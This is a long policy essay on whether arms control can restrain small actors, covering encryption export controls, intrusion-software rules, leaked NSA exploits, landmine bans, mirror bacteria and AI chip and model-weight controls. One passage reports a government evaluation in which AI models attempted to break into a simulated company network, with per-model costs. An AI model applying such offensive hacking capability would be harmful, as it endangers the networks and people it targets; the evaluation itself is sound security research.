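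Blinding lasers were also easy to give up because armies had little need of them, but armies in Ukraine badly want autonomous weapons, which makes production hard to stop. Iran, the Houthis' most important supplier, does not belong to the convention. A ban would hardly affect the third source, because a group can add targeting software to a shop-bought drone using only products that a treaty would leave on the market.

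How much a ban would help therefore depends on how good the home-made version is. If a weapon that works reliably in large numbers needs factory production and military testing, cutting off state supplies would keep most groups years behind, long enough for defences to improve. If a hobbyist can achieve most of that performance with free software, the ban would mainly limit states. The history of piloted drones suggests that groups can mount short-range attacks on their own but need a state's help for long-range ones. Islamic State armed its quadcopters without a sponsor, while the Houthis needed Iranian designs and parts to reach Tel Aviv.

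On this view, the cuts of September 2026 removed some of the provisions most relevant to small actors. Rules on design and development would have applied to companies, which governments can inspect and fine before a product reaches anybody. Such rules could, for example, have required companies to prevent buyers from switching off the need for human approval. The text is now limited to the laws of war, which leaves out crime and policing, so it would not apply to a cartel's attack in a country that is not legally at war. The experts could reverse all these cuts by 2028 without settling the dispute over a complete ban, though Russia and the United States would have to accept provisions they have just had removed.

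In the meantime, the measures that affect a small group are domestic. Police can watch for theft of explosives, drone makers can limit where their products fly, and airports and bases can put up nets and detectors. The army that took Mosul had learned to fight under drones, using jammers and rifles, before any treaty on the subject was in prospect.

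## Encryption, intrusion software and export controls on code

Software is harder to control than a home-made drone, which still needs motors and a battery that somebody has to manufacture and sell. Anyone can copy a program at almost no cost, and once a copy is public, a licensing office cannot recall it. The US government ran into this problem in the 1990s, when it classed encryption software as a munition.

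### Pretty Good Privacy and the munitions list

Encryption turns a message into text that only somebody with the right key can read. Governments and armies kept the science largely to themselves until the 1970s, when academics and companies took it up. The State Department licensed encryption exports under the same rules as tank exports. In evidence that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a department official explained that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets keep their communications from the United States. The official also mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers, so concern about small actors was one reason for the controls.

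In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people encryption no government was known to be able to break. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. By the time prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, people all over the world were using PGP.

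Under the rules, source code, the form of a program that people write and read, could be exported freely on paper but needed a licence on a floppy disk. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version's code and turned them back into a working program. Officials had foreseen something like this and had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

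Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that they covered encryption but not hash functions, common programs that reduce data to a short fingerprint, although it was easy to build one from the other. He wrote Snuffle, a program less than four printed pages long, partly to show how absurd this was. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, a set of instructions in English, and even his academic paper about it. The department did not concede that the paper was exempt until after he sued.

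In May 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. The government argued that it was controlling what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority answered that programmers write source code for one another to read, and that text does not lose its constitutional protection because a computer can also use it. The rules made researchers get permission before publishing, let officials refuse on vague national security grounds, and allowed no appeal to a court. The judges did not decide whether the same protection covers object code, the version a machine runs. They also noted that the government had not claimed that publication would put the country in direct and immediate danger, so the ruling left room for controls on something more harmful than Snuffle.

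The Bernstein ruling never became settled law, though people often cite it as having established that code is speech. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned within days that whether it would stand was "a huge 'if'". The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened the export rules before the rehearing, and the judges sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000. The same month, a different appeals court held in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger that the Constitution protects source code.

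### What the controls delayed

The government had been loosening its controls on encryption exports for some years. In the mid-1990s companies could easily get permission to export encryption only if its keys were no more than 40 bits long. At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved responsibility for civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Officials dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000 companies could sell most retail encryption products abroad after a single review, and anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government.

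The export limits allowed only encryption that a moderately rich organisation could break. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Trying every possible key of the 128-bit length used by PGP would have taken it more than 100 billion billion years.

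The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption. Netscape, then the leading browser company, shipped a 40-bit version to the rest of the world, and many Americans used it too because downloading the strong version meant proving where they lived. American intelligence probably gained several years in which most foreign web traffic was weakly protected. But anyone who wanted strong encryption could get PGP from 1991, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The controls mainly affected people who used whatever came with their computer. Some terrorists and smugglers are careless enough to do that, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how many of them the weak versions exposed.

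Export controls on encryption cost American companies sales to foreign competitors and led some cryptographers to hold back work for fear of breaking the rules. In a 1996 study quoted by the Ninth Circuit, software vendors said they had good reason not to complain in public, because they depended on the officials who issued licences. Some of the harm outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that a large share of the web's secure sites still accepted encryption that had been weakened for export in the 1990s, which left their visitors open to eavesdropping.

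The controls failed because copying code was free and foreign programmers were competent. Rivalry between states does not explain the failure, since the Cold War had just ended and America's allies had their own export controls. Online banking and shopping now depend on strong encryption, so most people are better off for it.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement maintains the main international list of controlled software. In 1996 it replaced a Cold War body set up to keep Western technology from the Soviet bloc. Nelson (2022) explains in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* that the arrangement has a broader aim, which is to prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional weapons and stop buyers from passing those weapons on. Its lists range from battle tanks to dual-use radar, sensors and lasers. The 42 members, which include Russia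 but not China or Israel, agree on the lists by consensus, and each member then issues its own licences.

In 2013 the members added an entry on intrusion software, after reports that European firms had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They defined intrusion software as software designed to get past a device's protections and take data from it or change how its programs run. The entry controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate such software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. It did not control the software itself, partly because that would have made an exporter of anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop.

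Controlling that knowledge caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program has to tell the manufacturer, often in another country, how an attacker could use it. That explanation is also knowledge that helps someone develop intrusion software. In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed even broader rules for the United States. Nelson describes furious opposition from companies, which feared the rules would stop them from warning one another about threats and limit "bug bounty" programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. The rules could have left the public less safe, because a flaw stays open to attackers while the person who found it waits for permission to report it.

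The United States abandoned the draft and asked the other members to revise the entry. In December 2017 they exempted people who report flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the entry in other ways. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members had agreed on the original entry. The 2017 changes made the control depend more on what people do with the information, which suits a technology in which attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly defines a weapon by its purpose.

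Licensing can still restrain a company that sells spyware openly to governments, but it doesn't stop someone from stealing the company's code and publishing it. In July 2015 a hacker published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company with an export licence. The files included the source code of its main product.

Nelson argues that control lists are falling behind technology in three ways. New technologies appear faster than the diplomats and engineers who maintain the lists can add them. Designs and the software that runs weapons are becoming digital, so they evade rules written for physical goods. Together, speed and digitisation spread the technology so widely that proliferation becomes more likely and states can keep a latent military capability that they could later turn into weapons.

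Digitisation explains these cases best, since PGP left the United States without going through customs. Speed explains less than she suggests. Faster computers did make the 40-bit and 56-bit limits obsolete, but Wassenaar's members spent years repairing a bad definition, and a quicker committee might have made the same mistake sooner. The Hacking Team leak supports her point about the spread of technology. Her point about latent capability concerns governments and matters less for a criminal group that wants to use a tool immediately.

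Her remedies include faster updates, more coordination between regimes, and continuous involvement of industry. The 2013 entry supports involving industry more than it supports faster updates, because working security researchers could have pointed out the problem before the members voted. She also cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that banning an activity can make it more attractive. Snuffle is a small example, since Bernstein wrote it partly because the rules annoyed him.

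### The National Security Agency's stolen tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody has publicly established who they were. In April 2017 they released an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) that worked against many versions of Windows. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it, and two of the most damaging cyberattacks in history followed within eleven weeks.

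| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Reach | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Mainly Ukraine, then multinational companies |
| Estimated total damage | $4 billion to $8 billion | About $10 billion |
| Known losses | £92 million and some 19,000 cancelled appointments for the health service in England | About $870 million at Merck, $400 million at FedEx and up to $300 million at Maersk |
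| Blamed on | North Korea | Russian military intelligence |

The totals are rough. The three companies together lost less than $1.6 billion to NotPetya, so most of the White House's $10 billion figure rests on estimates of losses elsewhere. Both governments deny responsibility, but the United States and Britain publicly blamed them, and American prosecutors later charged named individuals.

If those attributions are right, neither attack shows that a small actor can do $10 billion of damage. North Korea and Russia both had professional hacking units before the leak, and NotPetya did not depend on the stolen exploit alone. The leak shows only that someone could steal a weapon that one of the world's best-funded agencies had kept secret, and that within weeks anyone could get it for free. No export control applied, because nobody had exported anything in the ordinary sense. As with the anthrax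 that the FBI traced to a US Army laboratory, a government had first failed to secure its own stock.

Criminals also used the exploit, mostly to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. They did far less damage than the two states, but this is weak evidence of what they could have done, since a gang that earns money from a computer wants it to keep working.

Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, are a better guide to what small actors can do. In 2024 one attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country struggled to get paid, and the attack cost the company's owner, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion that year. The gang is not known to have needed a hacking tool stolen from a government. So criminals can already do economic damage on roughly the scale of WannaCry, although very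 few deaths have been traced to such attacks.

An exploit, unlike a gun or a copy of PGP, also stops working on a machine once the flaw it uses is patched. Organisations that had updated Windows in time were safe from WannaCry, whoever was behind it. Patching is the cheapest form of deterrence by denial, and an agency that discovers a flaw can help by telling the manufacturer instead of keeping the flaw for its own use. In November 2017 the United States published the rules its agencies use to make that choice.

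### Norms, a convention and a code of practice

Governments have since worked on three kinds of international rules. The oldest are eleven voluntary norms that experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on at the UN in 2015. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. They should also try to stop malicious tools from spreading. The WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks took place about two years later.

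The norms affect a small actor only if the government where it operates chooses to act, and some governments find such groups useful. A permanent UN forum on the subject held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. According to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), delegates complained that state operations, criminal groups and activist hackers were becoming harder to tell apart, and that states used proxies to deny involvement. Several also said that AI was making attacks easier for groups with few resources. Delegates disagreed about who should appoint the leaders of the working groups and whether governments could exclude outside experts.

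The UN Convention against Cybercrime deals with small actors much more directly, because it obliges members to criminalise hacking, ransomware, and various online frauds and sexual offences. It also helps police, who often need evidence from a company abroad before somebody deletes it. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) explains that members can use contacts on duty around the clock to ask one another to preserve data quickly while a formal request goes through.

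The convention needs 40 ratifications and is not yet in force. By November 2026, 95 states had signed it but only three had ratified it, which The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) lists as Vietnam, Qatar and Azerbaijan. The United States did not sign at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, and a US spokesperson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still reviewing the text. Qatar ratified with a reservation, recorded in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, that exempts it from three articles on sexual offences but not from its duties on hacking. A larger weakness is that many ransomware gangs work from Russia, which signed the convention but does not extradite its own citizens.

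Governments are already arguing about a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that Russia's draft would add offences covering extremism, public disorder and historical content, and would widen powers of electronic surveillance. China's would criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before any new offences are created. Their caution is sensible, because a protocol that treats political speech as cybercrime would make democracies more reluctant to share evidence, including evidence against the gangs that all sides say they want to catch.

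Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial intrusion tools, such as spyware and hacking for hire. About 100 countries have bought them, according to British intelligence figures cited in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). Twenty-seven countries have signed a code for governments, which is "voluntary and non-binding" (UK government, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States*, 2025). On 11 November 2026 a conference of 43 countries produced guidelines for companies, but only 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed them. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales where serious misuse is a credible risk (Martin, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, 2026), but they face no penalty if they don't.

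The guidelines were a compromise. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Natalia Krapiva of the digital-rights group Access Now said campaigners had wanted compulsory "kill switches" that would let a seller disable a misused tool. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out that nobody has a clear way to track what governments do about either document. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), from the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, cites a Ukrainian study that found little sign that the code's signatories had so far changed how they handle these tools. Israel and India, which both have spyware companies, had not joined by July 2026.

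Panagiotopoulos also reports criticism that the process neglects the need for binding rules to keep such tools from non-state groups. This is a fair criticism of the text, but the approach could still help. Because exploits stop working over time, buyers need a supplier who keeps finding new ones, which makes a well-staffed company something of a chokepoint. Governments license these companies and are their main customers, so they could refuse to buy from any that sells carelessly. This would do little about criminals who develop their own tools, and it would be less effective if software could find new flaws without a skilled team.

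### Files for printed guns

Digital files for firearms raise a similar legal problem, though the outcome has been less serious so far. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published files for a mostly plastic, single-shot pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered his group to remove them under the same munitions rules it had applied to Snuffle, but copies stayed up on other sites. Since May 2021 the Commerce Department has required a licence to post certain files that a machine can use to make the main part of a gun.

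Designs for printed guns have since improved, and fighters in Myanmar have used partly printed guns against the army. New York police said that the gun they linked to the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024 appeared to be partly printed. But printed guns have killed very few people compared with factory-made ones, which are more reliable and, in the United States, easier to get.

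Unlike a leaked exploit, a file for a 3D-printed gun does no harm until somebody makes the gun, which takes a printer and usually some metal parts. Firing it takes ammunition, which most governments control, though that control has limits. The man who shot the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 had made his own gun and gunpowder at home, even though Japan has some of the strictest gun laws in the world. Guns also fire one bullet at a time, so a file that reaches a million people does not let any one of them kill thousands.

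## Landmines and mirror bacteria as tests of norms

Anyone who can build a gun at home can probably build a landmine too, and many armed groups do. No licensing office or inspectorate can reach these groups, so any restraint they show must come largely from norms, which are shared expectations about acceptable conduct, whether or not they are legally enforced. For more than 25 years, campaigners have asked armed groups to give up mines, which makes this one of the longest tests of whether norms can restrain them.

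### The Mine Ban Convention

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one that goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. The ban therefore covers improvised mines as well as factory-made ones, but not mines designed for vehicles or bombs that somebody watches and sets off by remote control.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, though they can ask for more time for clearance. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 members. Ninety-four countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared every minefield they knew of.

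The convention has no inspectorate. Member states report on themselves each year. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation, and if enough members agree, they can send a fact-finding team. The people who pushed for the treaty do most of the independent checking. Their coalition, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, publishes a yearly Landmine Monitor based on press reports, official databases and its own informants.

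Only states can join the landmine convention, so it reaches rebels through the criminal laws that members are supposed to pass. More than 50 members have not passed adequate ones, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Even where such laws exist, an extra charge would do little to deter a guerrilla who already faces life in prison for rebellion.

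### The Deed of Commitment

In 2000 members of the campaign founded Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, to ask armed groups directly to accept the ban. A group's leaders sign a Deed of Commitment, which Geneva Call and the government of the canton of Geneva countersign. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* explains that this lets groups "take ownership" of rules they generally cannot adopt formally. It adds that some groups did not know the laws of war already bound them.

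An armed group that signs Geneva Call's deed renounces mines completely, orders its fighters to comply, and agrees to help with clearance and to let Geneva Call check its compliance. The deed, as reproduced in ICRC's *Geneva Call, Puntland State of Somalia Adhering to a Total Ban*, also states that signing does not change the group's legal status. This clause is meant to reassure governments, which often worry that any agreement with rebels makes the rebels look like a state.

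Signatories report to Geneva Call, which also visits them and hears from local organisations. The deed allows Geneva Call to announce whether a group has complied, but provides no other penalty. Publicity matters only to a group that cares about its reputation. Visits also require access to a war zone, which the government fighting the group may refuse.

Geneva Call's *Adoption of the Mine Ban Convention* (2017) reported 49 signatories. The Landmine Monitor counts 48, plus 20 groups that made their own declarations and a few that gave up mines in a joint rebel declaration or a peace accord. It puts the total since 1997 at 70 or more. An exact count is not possible because groups split, dissolve or join governments. No group made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025.

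The published evidence on compliance is favourable, but most of it comes from Geneva Call, which runs the scheme. In a 2007 progress report, Geneva Call said that 29 signatories, nearly all of them at the time, had cooperated with monitoring. Twenty-one had reportedly taken steps to enforce the ban, such as training fighters or punishing those who broke it. Ten years later it said that signatories had "mainly respected" their commitments. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) also concludes that the deed can improve compliance, but both Bongard and Somer worked for Geneva Call. Destroyed stockpiles are firmer evidence than a group's own reports. In January 2019 the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, destroyed its last 2,485 stockpiled mines, according to Geneva Call.

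Even perfect compliance would not prove that the deed had changed anyone's behaviour, because groups with little use for mines are the most likely to sign. To isolate the deed's effect, researchers would have to compare signatories with similar groups that refused, and such groups are hard to find. Groups can also break promises that nobody monitors. The Taliban's leader declared mines un-Islamic in 1998, yet after 2001 his movement killed and maimed thousands of Afghan civilians with improvised mines.

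### What the casualty figures measure

The Landmine Monitor 2026, published on 24 November, records 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, reports that 1,955 of them died. The yearly total fell from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022, then began to rise again.

| Casualties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 6,279 | 6,929 |
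| From improvised mines | 2,077 | 1,530 |
| Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 |
| Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 |
| Afghanistan | 624 | 497 |
| Ukraine | 293 | 275 |

Syria accounts for 587 of the worldwide increase of 650 casualties. Refugees there were returning to land mined during the civil war. In Myanmar, where new mines are a bigger part of the problem, casualties fell slightly. The table therefore gives little support to the explanation, offered by campaigners and newspapers, that the increase was partly due to newly laid mines. Casualties lag behind mine-laying, and they also depend on who walks on mined land.

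The casualty figures for improvised mines better reflect armed groups' use of mines, although armed groups don't lay all of them. According to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026), improvised mines caused about a quarter fewer casualties in 2025 than in 2024, but still more than any other type of device. Human Rights Watch lists armed groups using anti-personnel mines in Colombia, India, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sudan, and parts of western and central Africa. In the previous year's report, ten of the 13 countries where armed groups had used mines were members of the convention, so the groups there were using weapons that the governments they were fighting had agreed to ban.

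Colombia shows another weakness in promises by armed groups. The FARC, a guerrilla army, renounced mines when it made peace in 2016, but fighters who rejected the peace left the organisation and went on laying them. Colombian officials recorded 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024, about 70% of which they attributed to these dissidents, and 788 more in the first seven months of 2025. A state is still bound by its treaties when its government changes, but no such rule binds a rebel faction to a promise made by leaders it has disowned.

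### Why some groups give up mines

A group that renounces mines usually wants something from people who oppose mines. If it hopes to govern a country or to be taken seriously by foreign diplomats, a public promise is an easy way to look responsible. The political scientist Hyeran Jo found in her 2015 book *Compliant Rebels* that rebels who seek legitimacy tend to respect the laws of war more than those who don't. Many groups also depend on villagers for food, shelter and recruits, and the villagers' children and cattle step on the mines. The group's own fighters step on them too, especially at night on ground that another unit mined. Since the deed still allows bombs set off by remote control, a group can sign it without giving up explosives.

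These motives do not always stop armed groups from using mines. India's Maoist insurgents have warned villagers about mined areas and admitted responsibility for a death, but they continue to lay mines. On Myanmar's border with Bangladesh, the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, charges people for safe passage through minefields. One woman told the Landmine Monitor that she and her brother each paid about $4.70 before soldiers showed them a safe path. Giving up a weapon is also difficult when the enemy keeps it. Myanmar's army and the militias fighting it both use mines widely. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes a co-author of the Monitor as saying that almost two-thirds of the country's townships are now contaminated.

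None of the reasons for giving up mines would have persuaded Aum Shinrikyo. The sect wanted nothing from the commuters it tried to kill, and it hid its weapons from most of its own members, so neither group's disapproval could restrain it. Even a group that governs a population may not care what people think. Islamic State ruled millions of people and left mines in their streets and houses as it retreated.

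Partial compliance with a norm also protects people less when a single use of a weapon can kill on a large scale. If half of 100 similar mine-laying groups stop, about half of the new mines are never laid. But suppose 100 groups could each start a pandemic, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one pandemic that year is 99.4%, and it is still 92% if half the groups renounce the weapon and keep their word.

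### Five states leave

The first states to leave the Mine Ban Convention were all worried about Russia. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased". Finland followed in April, although its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026.

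The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers and Finland plans to begin making a million in 2028. All five countries had previously voted for the yearly UN resolution promoting the convention and had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine.

The military commanders of Latvia and Estonia had seen no need to leave the mine ban treaty. In January 2024 Latvia's commander said that mines do little against mechanised infantry and that someone has to watch a minefield day and night. In December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, Estonia's commander told parliament that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, told reporters that governments want to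 show voters they are doing something, and asked how mines could stop drones.

The governments have a better military argument than she allows, because Russian minefields badly slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. But those minefields also contained anti-tank mines, which the convention permits, so it is hard to tell how much the banned anti-personnel mines contributed.

Either way, this is strong evidence for the view that rivalry between states, more than technology, is breaking arms control. Mines were already cheap when all five countries joined the treaty, and they did not become cheaper or deadlier in the three months after Estonia's commander spoke. The five would almost certainly have stayed if Russia had been a less threatening neighbor.

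In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention while at war with Russia. Human Rights Watch says this is unlawful, since the convention has no provision for suspension and a member at war cannot escape its duties by withdrawing. Ukraine has since used 3D-printed mines and dropped others from drones. Printing helped Ukraine break the rule, but it did so because Russia had invaded.

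The withdrawals may also make Geneva Call's work harder, because a militia in Myanmar can now ask why it should give up a weapon that Finland, which is at peace, is preparing to manufacture. But armed groups had already gone more than a year without making new promises when the withdrawals began, so the withdrawals did not start that lull.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to establish a norm against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, and many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, recognise microbes largely by the shape of their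 molecules, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in the journal *Science* along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and said they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems. According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *SOS για τα «βακτήρια καθρέφτες»* (2024), they concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would be safe. The group also asked funders to make clear that they would not support such work. It did not ask for an end to research on individual mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and may make good drugs.

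The warning was more persuasive because several of the 38 who gave it had, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

Scientists still disagree about how dangerous such a bacterium would be. Vaughn Cooper, a microbiologist at the University of Pittsburgh and one of the 38, told reporters that it would cause lethal infections "that would spread without check", according to ZME Science's *Scientists Call for a Global Pause on Creating “Mirror Life”*. The *Science* article was more careful and described only what could happen. A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage, because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. According to KZ24 (2026),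 a Russian-language news site, British government science advisers have pointed out that its reversed structure might help it evade the immune system but might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Nobody can settle this by experiment without making the organism, so the case rests on what is known about mirror molecules and ordinary microbes.

Estimates of the time available also vary. The 38 thought the capability was at least a decade away and would take major advances and large investments. Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester, one of the 38, said it would probably take a few decades.

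It is harder to agree on where research should stop, because some of the tools that chemists want for making mirror drugs would also be steps towards a mirror cell. Banning only the finished organism would barely hinder medicine, but it would allow laboratories to develop most of the parts. Banning the tools would be safer but would delay useful drugs, and the danger may turn out to be small.

By late 2026 the response consisted mostly of advice. KZ24 reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, and that RAND published a strategy in July for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss the risks and possible rules. The Economist urged governments to agree not to fund mirror organisms, to control orders for unusual biochemical components, and to restrict AI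 systems that might help. Its appeal on funding suggests that governments had not yet reached a general agreement on it. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but it allows research for peaceful purposes, and such research would most likely produce the first one.

### Acting before anyone can do it

Restraint is easy when there is nothing to give up. No company sells mirror bacteria, no army has plans that depend on them, and it is hard to see what use an army would have for a microbe that could infect its own soldiers and crops. Governments similarly banned blinding lasers before any army had widely deployed them. They banned landmines after decades of use, and five governments left the landmine convention when they felt threatened.

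Few laboratories could attempt the work, which also helps. They rely on a small number of funders and publish in the same journals, so colleagues would probably notice a serious effort. If each laboratory has only a small chance of breaking the norm, the norm protects much better with ten laboratories than with a thousand.

Gene editing shows that one researcher can break a norm once many people have the tools. By 2018 most scientists in the field agreed that it was too early to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but many laboratories could do it. That November He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, which may have discouraged others, but punishment would be much less use against a microbe that had escaped and was multiplying. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute,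 says that absolute biological containment does not exist, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»*. RAND argues that it may be too late to regulate mirror life by trial and error once the first viable organism exists.

A norm among scientists could therefore protect against small actors who would never accept it themselves. Aum Shinrikyo failed with ordinary bacteria and could not have invented a mirror cell, but a similar group might steal one from a university or copy a published method. For now, the people who need persuading have careers, employers and funders they could lose if others disapproved of their work. That advantage will shrink as progress in AI and synthetic biology makes the work easier. The norm also offers little protection against a government that does the work in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after helping to write the ban on them.

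## Controls on AI chips and model weights

Few companies can train a leading AI model, because training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Governments can count these chips and license their sale. The finished model, however, is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can copy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out. This contrast holds for using an existing model, but making a leading one still depends on a chokepoint, the supply of chips, that is about as narrow as the one for nuclear weapons.

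### Making a model and running one

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. Three firms make almost all the fast memory that the chips need. A sect or a gang could not reproduce this supply chain, and an order for 20,000 chips would be hard to hide. Training also takes engineers who know how to keep that many chips working together for months, which is another kind of tacit knowledge.

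Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A large open-weight model has about a trillion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A small company can buy such a server, and anyone with a credit card can rent one by the hour. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models from a year or less earlier.

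*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of hacking with open-weight and closed models. A long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with a closed model from Anthropic. The same attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, though neither got as far as the best closed models.

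Chips still limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once. A state that wants to run a million copies needs a large data centre, but a criminal who wants to run ten needs only a few servers. Chip controls therefore restrain governments and large companies much more than they restrain small actors.

### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. It designed these controls to slow the Chinese government's military use of AI and gave little attention to small actors.

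The first rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data, so Nvidia reduced the data speed and legally sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model, whose low cost startled American investors in January 2025. The Commerce Department closed this loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

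Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. It also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Open-weight models were exempt, so even the broadest American rule left companies free to publish weights. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of the H20 to China in April, and it allowed them again in July. In January 2026, it began considering, case by case, sales to China of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power.

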